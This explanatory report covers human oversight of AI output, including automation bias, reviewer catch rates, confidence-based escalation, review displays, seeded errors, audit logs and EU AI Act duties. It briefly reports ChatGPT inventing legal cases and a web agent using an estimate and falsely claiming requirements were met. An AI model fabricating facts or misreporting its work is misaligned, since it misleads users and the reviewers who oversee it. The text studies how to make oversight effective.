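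Planning an agency's use of AI requires assuming a success rate for the human reviewers. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system that flags possible mistakes in US food benefit payments for people to review. The researchers assume that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that the AI flags. If reviewers correct only 60%, combining AI flags with ordinary review brings 24 jurisdictions to the target, compared with 27 if they correct all of them.

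The conclusion is therefore fairly robust, but the 80% would be a bad assumption for reviewers who have to find errors without help. In the simulation, four out of five flags mark real errors, so reviewers know roughly where to look and have good reason to expect an error.

*Mata v. Avianca* is a well-known example of sign-off without review. In 2023, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting court filing without reading the cases it cited, six of which didn't exist. The airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find those cases. When the court asked for copies, Schwartz and LoDuca submitted text that ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

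Checking whether a case exists takes a minute or two in a legal database, so difficulty can't explain this failure. LoDuca trusted a colleague he had worked with for many years and signed the work without checking it. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but it shows that a professional can sign work they haven't reviewed, even with their license at stake.

### Research that strengthened wrong answers

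Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found in *Confirmation bias* that when a reviewer takes the time to check an AI's answer, this can make things worse. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes, and a reviewer who has just read the AI's answer may already believe it.

In one study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They could discuss each question with GPT-3.5, which they knew was right most of the time. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's original answer was wrong on exactly one of the four. After the discussion, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer.

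Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, however, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. The researchers credited participants with drawing out contradictions or piecing together the answer in 40 cases, or 21% of the 192.

The overall score implies that participants also failed to give the right answer in about 18% of the cases where the model had been right. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, they lost about 100 correct answers to these false rejections, more than the 72 they gained. A final check with the same rates would leave the research firm with more errors than it started with.

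Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They did better when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

The second study gave people more time and outside sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Again, 75% of the model's answers were right. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who could earn $15 for every correct answer.

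The people who saw the AI's answers had a final accuracy of 73% to 74%. A smaller group of ten people, who did the research without seeing any AI answers, scored 73%. Up to 16 hours of research per person produced no improvement over accepting the model's answers.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people treated support for any part of the model's argument as support for its conclusion. The firm's analyst could easily do the same by confirming that this year's revenue is $412 million and taking that as support for the 15.1% growth rate, when the error is in last year's figure.

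The research helped somewhat, since participants moved more strongly toward the model's right answers than toward its wrong ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that participants knew little about. When they reanalyzed an older experiment with better results, they concluded that the human judges had probably helped because they had knowledge the model lacked. That advantage will shrink as models gain more knowledge. An analyst with the right filing still has it, because the filing settles the question regardless of what information the model has.

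### Experts doing their own work

Of the studies Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, nine found automation bias and four found little or none. Participants in experiments often have little reason to care whether the AI is right, and Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that this explains much of the disagreement among studies.

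Most of the studies that found automation bias either used crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, or gave experts a task that didn't match their jobs. Three studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it, and all four studies that found little or none also had experts doing their own kind of work. A crowd worker guessing whether a stranger will commit another crime wants to finish quickly, while a doctor choosing a treatment has to face the consequences.

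This is encouraging for the research firm, whose analyst reads filings for a living. But the comparison rests on just over a dozen studies, which differed in their tasks as well as their participants. Many of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking a fact about the past.

Expertise seems to reduce automation bias, especially when the expert can compare the output with something reliable, but a firm can't assume that hiring an expert removes it. The radiologists were experts doing a familiar task, and a wrong suggestion still misled even the most experienced of them more often than not. LoDuca, a practicing lawyer, also missed the errors in a real filing he signed.

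### Why one average would mislead

The table below sets out the main results. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Task | Reviewers | Type of error | Catch rate or nearest measure | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review an agent's code | 36 programmers aged 19 to 35 | Seeded defects that passed the automatic checks | 39% fixed | — |
| Rate mammograms | 27 radiologists | Wrong suggested ratings | 20% to 46% rated correctly, depending on experience | 18% to 20% |
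| Answer specialist questions | 192 people online | The model's own wrong answers | 38% answered correctly | About 18% |
| Diagnose written cases | 22 physicians | Deliberate errors in three of six recommendations | About 62% diagnosed correctly (estimate) | — |
| Correct speech-recognition notes | Clinicians | Transcription errors | 88% fewer clinically significant errors | — |
| Identify something with AI advice | West Point cadets and the public | Wrong recommendations | No catch rate; 3.9% and 9.0% switched to a wrong answer | — |

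Whether the handoff check is worthwhile depends on which studies are in the table. With 30% used for the radiologists, the first five results average 51%, just above the 47% the firm needs. Without the speech-recognition notes, the average drops to 42%, and the check is no longer worthwhile. Adding Anthropic's result, in which testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, would lower the average further.

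The percentages also measure different things. Programmers had to find and repair a defect, while physicians only had to name the right illness and could do so without looking at the AI's advice. Weighting the studies by size wouldn't fix this, and would give the most influence to the 192 people who answered questions outside their own fields.

A catch rate also means little without the false rejection rate. Someone who rejects 38% of all answers at random will catch 38% of the wrong ones. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study did better than that, because they rejected only about 18% of the right answers. We can't make this comparison for the four rows with a dash.

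The research firm therefore needs to measure its own catch rate, which may take longer than it expects. If the analyst catches 30 of 50 seeded errors, the measured rate is 60%, with a margin of about 14 points either way, so the true rate could still be 47%. With 100 seeded errors, the margin shrinks to about 10 points.

But if the firm put all 100 seeded errors into a single month's 120 tables, nearly every table would contain an error, and the analyst would soon check far more carefully than usual. Seeding one table in ten would take a little over eight months. Even then, about one table in eight would be wrong, compared with one in 33 normally, so the true catch rate could still be lower than the one the firm measured.

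## Which cases to send to reviewers and what to show them

The research firm extracts 200 tables a month, and its analyst has time to check 120 of them. If the firm picks those 120 at random, the analyst will never see about 40% of the misread figures and will miss some of the rest. Without moving the checkpoint, the firm can choose the tables more carefully and change what it shows the analyst.

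### Escalating the cases the AI is least sure of

In selective review, the system accepts some cases automatically and escalates the others to a person. The usual rule is a confidence threshold. The firm has the AI rate its confidence in each table from 0 to 100%, and the analyst checks every table rated below a chosen number.

This helps only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose the firm extracts 1,000 tables over five months, 30 of them contain a misread figure, and the 200 tables with the AI's lowest confidence scores fall below the threshold and go to the analyst. As before, the analyst catches 60% of errors, each catch saves $1,600, and each review costs $22.60.

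| | Useful confidence | Uninformative confidence | Misleading confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong tables among the 200 | 21 | 6 | 2 |
| Errors caught, on average | 12.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Loss avoided | $20,160 | $5,760 | $1,920 |
| Cost of review | $4,520 | $4,520 | $4,520 |
| Net gain | $15,640 | $1,240 | −$2,600 |

The result in the middle column is no better than choosing 200 tables at random. The result in the last column is a real risk with column slips, because the AI may assign high confidence to $358 million, which is clear in the filing, and much lower confidence to a correct figure from a blurry scan.

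Useful confidence scores also help the firm decide when to stop checking. Suppose the next 400 tables contain only 6 of the remaining 9 errors. Checking them would cost $9,040 and avoid $5,760 of loss, so the firm should skip them even though the analyst has time.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much review different AI systems need to reach the same reliability. It tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The systems answered yes, no, or one of two kinds of "can't tell", and stated their confidence.

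With a confidence threshold, the reliability of the whole arrangement is:

(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × success rate of reviewers)

The researchers used half of the cases to choose each system's threshold, aiming 5 percentage points above the target, then tested it unchanged on the other half. A threshold passed only if the lower end of the estimate, at 95% confidence, still reached the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of thresholds passed with the 5-point margin and 46% passed without it. A firm whose threshold just meets the target on old tables should expect to miss the target on new ones.

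At a target of 76%, two systems with almost identical accuracy needed different amounts of review:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 60.1% | 68.1% |
| Cases sent to review, if reviewers succeed 90% of the time | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Cases sent to review, if reviewers succeed 80% of the time | 68.8% | 41.6% |
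| Cases sent to review, if reviewers always succeed | 27.2% | 25.6% |

A value of 50% in the second row would mean that confidence was useless. Sonnet 5 did better on this measure, so a confidence threshold could safely accept more of its answers. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with this measure (−0.12).

No person reviewed any of these cases. The 39.2% and 29.6% are based on the assumption that reviewers get 90% of escalated cases right. With an assumed accuracy of 80%, the average review burden over all systems and targets rose from 53.0% to 76.3%, and every case went to a person in 311 of the 496 combinations. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 was 27 points at 80% accuracy and less than 2 points with perfect reviewers.

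A 90% success rate for reviewers is optimistic. If Sonnet 5 was as accurate on the second half of the cases as on the first, about 46% of its escalated answers were already right. With a false rejection rate of 2%, reviewers would have to correct about 83% of the wrong answers to reach 90%. At the 60% catch rate the research firm assumes, they would succeed about 77% of the time. Sonnet 5's threshold would still pass, because it requires a success rate of only 67.7%, but the final reliability would be lower than the published estimate.

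The comparison at a single target also depends partly on which confidence values each model happens to use. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, but Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on 33.9%. A threshold can only fall between values that a model actually uses, and the nearest one for Qwen sent far more cases to review than the target required. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values and could reach the target only by sending every case to review.

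Sending every "can't tell" answer to a person, along with any low-confidence yes or no, can work as well as using a confidence threshold alone. The researchers expected this rule to waste reviews, but it sent slightly fewer cases to people on average, 48.9% compared with 53.0%. One reason may be that the systems were overconfident in some of their "can't tell" answers. When they called a case medically ambiguous, they were right about 34% of the time but reported an average confidence of 80%. The research firm could similarly check every filing with restated accounts, whatever confidence the AI reports.

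Real confidence scores also separate right from wrong answers less well than the useful scores in the firm's example. If the firm's AI separated right from wrong tables as well as Sonnet 5 did, and its scores followed bell curves, the 200 tables with the lowest scores would contain 12 or 13 of the 30 errors instead of 21. The net gain would be about $7,500, still six times the gain from checking 200 random tables.

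### Why some confident cases still need a check

Even with useful confidence scores, 9 of the firm's 30 wrong tables are among the 800 that nobody checks, so they don't appear as errors in the firm's review records. If companies changed the layout of their filings and the 9 became 40, the analyst's records might look the same. The firm therefore needs to check a random sample of the tables above the threshold.

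Some errors can't be flagged from the case file alone. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, the simulation of US food benefits described earlier, assumes that an AI can flag a wage that a caseworker copied wrongly but not income from a job the applicant never disclosed. A statistical risk score could still rank that household near the top for review, because it uses patterns from past errors. In the simulation, choosing cases by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags. The size of that advantage depends on assumptions that favor flags: checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while checking one part of an unflagged case takes 10 minutes and corrects a real error 50% of the time.

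Neither method shows how many errors it misses. The food benefit program estimates that number from random samples of households, which states draw every month. Auditors interview these households again and collect new information. They can find the undisclosed job because they don't rely on the file.

The firm can calculate how many tables it needs to sample. At a 60% catch rate, checking a table pays for itself if more than about 2.4% of such tables are wrong ($22.60 ÷ $960). According to *Counting the Bandages*, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below this limit takes a sample of about 3 divided by the limit, or 126 tables, if none are wrong. If one is wrong, it takes about 200. At 20 tables a month, the firm would need at least six months.

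This assumes that the analyst finds every error in the sample. If the analyst misses 40% of them, a clean sample would have to contain about 210 tables to justify the same conclusion. Checking the sample more carefully than ordinary tables makes sense, because each sampled table represents many that nobody will open.

### A clearer display that caught no more errors

What reviewers see on the screen can make a case easier or harder to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

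In the first study, participants saw the usual record of the agent's steps, with text and screenshots. They found it long and repetitive and missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price, so it used an estimate, and only three participants noticed.

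The second study compared three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written answer with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 s |
| Answer with linked evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

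Each display came with different questions, so some of the gap may be due to differences in question difficulty. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The research firm's analyst could likewise accept a wrong answer after seeing that the AI opened the right filing, found the revenue table and divided correctly.

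In the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full record, with links to the evidence. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had met. Each participant checked four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
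| Confidence when they missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The 4-point gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgments out of 48, both on answers that were right. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They wrongly rejected two right answers with the ordinary record and none with the new display.

The green ticks may explain the higher confidence. The display showed a tick even when the agent's record wrongly claimed that it had met a requirement. With only 12 people, the results are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the time saving includes zero. But a firm that judged the display by speed and reviewers' confidence would conclude that it worked very well, although it didn't help reviewers catch more wrong answers.

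### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Other remedies are meant to make the reviewer check more carefully. For the research firm, each extra minute costs $1 per table, and the expected loss from misread figures is $48. A remedy that takes an extra minute therefore pays for itself if it raises the catch rate by about 2 percentage points.

One approach is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, a form of what researchers call cognitive forcing. According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. But the summary also describes a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a trial with medical students in which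 cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic errors.

Asking reviewers questions about an AI's plan has also had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before making a final judgment, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say how the result would change if the AI altered a step, a third had to do both, and a fourth was asked no questions.

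People asked to identify assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those asked to consider altered steps. But neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions, so the study doesn't show that the questions are worth adding. The questions didn't noticeably increase the mental effort people reported. Participants rated the questions about altered steps as more helpful, although the group that answered them accepted flawed work most often.

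The paper's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, gives the opposite result. In it, asking people to identify assumptions roughly halved the odds of a correct judgment compared with asking no questions. The model also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors, so wrong judgments may have been counted as right ones. Either way, the evidence for these questions is weak.

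The research firm can use a stricter version, because its figures have a definite right answer. The analyst types the five most important numbers from the filing before the screen shows the AI's table. Ordinary code then compares the two sets and highlights any difference. The AI's $358 million can't sway the analyst, who hasn't seen it yet. If this takes three extra minutes, it has to raise the catch rate by about 6 points to justify the time. That seems likely for those five figures, but the check doesn't help catch errors in the rest of the table.

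### Evidence beside each claim

Showing the source next to each claim should help when it makes checking quicker. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem without the AI. A link to the right line of a filing meets that condition, but a paragraph of the AI's reasoning about the figure probably doesn't.

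Evidence can also reassure people who don't read it closely. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants accepted wrong answers because the screen showed supporting evidence, and several didn't open all the screenshots. A link to the cell the AI read could even make the column slip harder to catch, because the analyst would see $358 million in both the table and the filing. The screen has to show the whole revenue line with its column headings, so the analyst can see that the figure is from the wrong year.

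### Shorter sessions, training and seeded errors

People often suggest limiting how many cases a person reviews in one session. This fits Anthropic's finding that testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but the test didn't include a limit. A limit helps only if someone fresh reviews the remaining cases. An analyst who stops after 50 tables has a higher catch rate than one who continues, but catches fewer errors in total.

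General training has a poor record, since even physicians trained in AI did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong. Practice with known errors is more promising. The programmers who reviewed an agent's code fixed more silent defects after seeing their early results.

Seeded errors can provide such practice during normal work. The software changes one figure in every tenth table, records the change, and restores the correct figure before the next step, whatever the analyst decides. The analyst learns immediately whether they caught the error. If reading that feedback takes two minutes, the cost averages 20 cents per table, and raising the catch rate by half a percentage point would more than cover it. Seeding also makes errors more frequent, which may keep the analyst alert. The seeded errors should include missing notes as well as wrong numbers, because omissions are easy to overlook.

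A test with planted errors should record what reviewers do as well as what they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they changed their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). An analyst who feels uneasy about a figure but approves it anyway hasn't caught the error, so the firm should count only corrections.

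### Telling the reviewer how often the AI is wrong

A firm might also tell reviewers the AI's error rate, so that they know how hard to look. *Counting the Bandages* tested this with copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewers, not people. Each reviewer could look up the source of any of the nine figures in a brief. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each error that reached the client as 10 hours. With those values, checking all nine figures is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

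In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. The experimenter told some reviewers the true rate and told others it was 3%.

| What the reviewer was told | Reviews with no lookups, out of 40 | Briefs that kept a wrong figure |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30% (true) | 0 | 0% |
| 3% (false) | 29 | 22.5% |

The false error rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but led to errors equivalent to 135 minutes, using the values in the instructions. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. Of the 40 reviewers that received the warning, 26 noted that the rate was unverified but checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure.

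The reviewers reasoned soundly from what they had been told. Three percent is below 4.5%, so skipping the check was cheaper. They also corrected every error that their lookups exposed. The problem was the 3% figure they were given, and a firm could easily make the same mistake by giving an AI reviewer last year's error rate after the filings have changed.

People may respond differently, because they don't usually calculate a break-even point and they form their own impression of the error rate from the cases they see. Still, the result is a good reason not to tell an analyst that the AI is "97% accurate" unless the firm has recently measured that on the same kind of table.

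Sometimes it is best to stop checking. In another part of the experiment, a cheaper model wrote 140 briefs without an error, which showed with 95% confidence that its error rate was below 2.1%, well under the 4.5% limit. Having a second model review those briefs corrected nothing and made the process cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write them alone.

### When a second reviewer helps

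A second reviewer helps only by catching errors the first one missed. Suppose two analysts each catch 60% of misread figures. If their misses are independent, both miss an error 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so together they catch 84%.

But some tables are hard for everyone, such as those with an ambiguous column heading. Suppose the second analyst still catches 60% of all errors but misses 60% of the ones the first analyst missed. Together they now miss 24% of errors (0.4 × 0.6) and catch 76%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second analyst catches no additional ones.

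The table shows what the second review is worth. Across all tables, the expected loss from misread figures is $48 per table. Of the 200 tables escalated with useful confidence, 21 are wrong, so the expected loss is $168 per table (10.5% × $1,600).

| Misses | Caught by at least one analyst | Extra loss avoided per table, all tables | Extra loss avoided per table, escalated tables |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
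| Independent | 84% | $11.52 | $40.32 |
| Partly shared | 76% | $7.68 | $26.88 |
| Identical | 60% | $0 | $0 |

A second review costs $22.60. It loses money on ordinary tables even if the analysts' misses are completely independent. On escalated tables, it pays for itself only if the misses are independent or partly shared, and only narrowly if they are partly shared.

Shared misses are common. In a software experiment cited by Amoei and colleagues, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. Each version was run on a million tests, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. In breast cancer screening, tumors that are hard for radiologists to diagnose tend to be hard for AI too.

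An AI may still be a better partner for a person than for another AI. Amoei and colleagues describe a comparison on 2,133 written medical cases, in which physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than one model's errors differed from another's. An AI reviewer is also cheap. If it costs the research firm $1 per table, including the time spent on its false alarms, it has to catch only about one in 20 of the errors the analyst misses to pay for itself.

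The firm should test any such reviewer first. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors that researchers planted in scientific papers. Two open models built to review machine learning papers found less than 3% of all the planted errors, even in machine learning papers.

Reviewers can also lose their independence when one sees the other's work. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues describe, an AI's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of the 58 cases examined when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. People may also try less hard when they know somebody else has checked. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, call this social loafing, which means making less effort in a team than alone. The risk seems to depend on how reliable the partner is. *Effects of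 blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites earlier research that found no loafing when the partner was only moderately reliable, and extra effort when the partner was poor. A second analyst is therefore most likely to make less effort when the first is very reliable.

The simplest precaution is to hide the first reviewer's decision until the second has made one. Amoei and colleagues recommend asking a third independent person if the two disagree, instead of automatically siding with either.

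It is hard to tell from ordinary work whether two reviewers miss the same errors, because errors are rare. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example in which a clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and an AI in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 of every 1,000 cases. Even then, an audit of 1,000 cases would pass the paper's proposed test only 3% of the time, and an audit of 20,000 cases would pass 60% of the time.

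Seeded errors make the measurement much easier. If the research firm gives both analysts the same 100 errors, it should expect about 16 to be missed by both if their misses are independent, and about 24 if their misses overlap as in the example. Chance could move either count by 7 or 8, so 100 errors are barely enough to distinguish the two cases.

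## Documenting checkpoints and meeting legal duties

Suppose a client complains that one of the research firm's reports gave the wrong growth rate. The person who set up the handoff check has left, and the firm can find only a list of names and times showing that someone approved every table. Nobody can tell whether the analyst saw the filing, or whether the check was meant to catch this kind of error.

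A good record shows which risk the checkpoint addresses, why it is placed where it is, who reviewed the work, what they saw, what they could do, what they decided and what happened next. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives a similar list and warns that many teams point to an organizational chart instead. A chart shows who the analyst's manager is, but not whether the analyst can stop a report.

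The firm needs two documents because some of these answers rarely change and others are new at every review. The design record describes the checkpoint, including that the analyst sees the filing, and the firm revises this record when the checkpoint changes. The firm adds an entry to the event log each time a review takes place, and only the log can show that the analyst opened the filing on a particular morning.

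### The design record

This is the design record for the handoff check on the extracted table. The results are invented, on the assumption that the firm has seeded one table in ten for a little over eight months.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Handoff check on the extracted table, version 3 |
| Person responsible | Head of research |
| Risk | The AI takes a figure from the wrong column or leaves out a note |
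| Position | After extraction, before calculation |
| Reason for the position | Later steps hide a wrong figure, and none of them reliably removes it |
| Cases reviewed | Tables below the confidence threshold (about 100 a month) and 20 random tables from the rest |
| Reviewer | An analyst who can read company accounts, with a named substitute |
| Evidence shown | The table beside the filing, including the whole revenue line and its column headings |
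| Reviewer's options | Approve, edit, send back to extraction, stop the report |
| If nobody responds | Hold the report |
| Catch rate | 62 of 100 seeded errors |
| False rejections | 26 of about 860 correct tables (3%) |
| Time per review | 20 minutes on average |
| Lowest worthwhile catch rate | 48%, if 3% of the tables are wrong |
| Not covered | Wording, recipient, and errors that begin after extraction |

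Each review now costs $22.90, up from $22.60, because the false rejection rate is 3% instead of 2%. Dividing $22.90 by the expected loss of $48 per table gives a minimum catch rate of 48%. With a margin of error of about 10 points, the true catch rate could be as low as 52%, which is still above the minimum. However, seeding may slightly overstate the analyst's performance.

The reason for the position is easy to leave out because it seems obvious to whoever chose it, but a successor needs it to recognize when the check no longer serves its purpose. For example, if the firm starts linking every figure in the report to the filing, a final check may become the better choice.

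### The event log

When the analyst finds the column slip, the log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Report 417, first version of the table |
| Checkpoint | Handoff check, version 3 |
| Extraction model | Model requested, and exact version used |
| Reason for review | Confidence below the threshold |
| Reviewer | The analyst's name |
| Evidence opened | Table; pages 41 and 42 of the filing |
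| Work on hold since | 9:40 |
| Review opened, decision made | 10:02, 10:21 |
| Options available | Approve, edit, send back, stop |
| Decision | Changed last year's revenue from $358 million to $398 million |
| Reason for the decision | The figure came from the column for the year before |
| What followed | Calculation ran at 10:22 and gave 3.5%; report sent at 14:10 |
| Seeded error | No (hidden until the analyst decides) |

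Records of approvals need the same detail as records of corrections. If the analyst approves a wrong table, the firm will want to know whether they opened the right page and overlooked the error or never opened the filing. A better screen might help in the first case, and more time or closer supervision in the second.

The field for the model comes from Kainan and Hershman (2026). *Agentic process evidence* proposes a signed record of the work that AI agents do on software. The record has separate fields for the model the user requested and the model that ran, so the firm could notice if its provider had switched models. The paper also recommends keeping the logs where the agent can't reach them. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software for managing code releases, and their paper describes the design without reporting how it performs in use.

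The log should also connect each step to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes a chain of records that runs from the source data to the final effect, with an entry for each handoff between agents. With these records, an analyst who finds a wrong figure in March can look up every report that used it since January.

### What a list of approvals proves

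In Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers, 910 approved a clearly dangerous command. A complete and accurate log of that test, with names and times, would show 910 finished reviews. It would prove that the reviews occurred, but not that they worked.

A digital signature lets the firm detect later changes to a log entry, but as Kainan and Hershman acknowledge, it doesn't show that the entry was true or complete when it was written. In their format, the reviewer's name is optional, and their worked example names the same person as both the owner of the work and its reviewer. A program can easily verify that the reviewer field is filled in, but not that the reviewer read the code.

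Janssen (2026) points out in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that whether a person could have stepped in depends on their having the authority and enough time to stop the action when it mattered. A log that lists only actions, times and permissions does not record either. The research firm's log might show that the analyst was on duty when the agent sent a report, but not that the analyst heard about it only afterwards. The entry above therefore includes the time the work went on hold and the options the analyst had.

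Janssen plans to test the argument by giving three panels of experts different amounts of detail about the same cases, but has no results yet. The basic point hardly needs an experiment, since experts can't learn a fact from a log that omits it. The experiment could show how often experts with too little detail admit that they can't tell, and how often they guess. Janssen also accepts that a record with all the right fields can still be false.

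IMDA suggests checking the log for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's, which can be a warning sign. This check is useful, but an outlier may be the only reviewer paying attention. In Anthropic's test, the people who refused the dangerous command were the outliers. To find out whether review works, the firm has to compare the log with known errors, so the design record should include the catch rate from seeded errors.

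### When to reassess a checkpoint

The numbers in the design record describe one model, one set of filings and one analyst. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes trigger a review, because a small change to one agent can affect all the workflows connected to it. For the handoff check, the list could be quite short:

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New extraction model or new layout of filings | Error rate, confidence threshold | Recheck a random sample and reset the threshold |
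| New tool or permission, such as sending tables directly to clients | Loss per error, chance to correct it later | Recalculate the loss and consider an approval prompt |
| New analyst or new review screen | Catch rate, false rejections, time per review | Repeat the test with seeded errors |
| More reports but no more review time | Share of tables reviewed, time per review | Add hours or narrow the trigger |
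| Change to a later step | Reason for the position | Compare the handoff check with a final check again |
| Catch rate below 48% | The check is worth its cost | Change the evidence shown, or drop the check |

Reassessment can also show that a checkpoint is no longer worthwhile. If a new model cuts the share of wrong tables from 3% to 1.5%, the expected loss falls to $24 per table. An analyst who catches 62% of the errors avoids $14.88 of that loss, but the review costs $22.90. At that catch rate, the review pays for itself only if more than about 2.3% of the tables are wrong. The firm could then limit review to the most doubtful tables and the random sample.

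Savings like this can be large. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer service agent, while model usage made up 20 to 25%. Pan accepts that a bank may need to keep a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely change anything, provided the bank can explain which risk it controls. The design record should state that reason. Otherwise, someone who later reviews the numbers will reasonably remove the checkpoint.

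Old permissions need reassessment too. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of the case studies in Singapore's framework, a user's permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project. A permanent permission can remain in force long after the project has gained access to customer data, although CodeBuddy can prompt the user again if a previously allowed command looks suspicious.

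### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that filter job applications or assess people's creditworthiness. The research firm's reports about companies probably fall outside this group. But if the firm used AI to screen its own job applicants, it would be the deployer (the organization using the system), and the system's supplier would be the provider.

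These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product safety laws, such as those on medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. An employer whose screening system was already in use in November 2027 may therefore have no duties under these rules until the provider significantly changes the design, which is another reason to record design changes.

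The main rule on human oversight is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
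- ignore, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop

Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risks, the context and how independently the system works. It requires human review at a specific step in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where the law treats it as disproportionate.

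*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose. It would clearly defeat the purpose at the research firm, which has 12,000 prompts a month, but it is doubtful that it would satisfy the letter. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a reviewer who gets five seconds per prompt can't do that.

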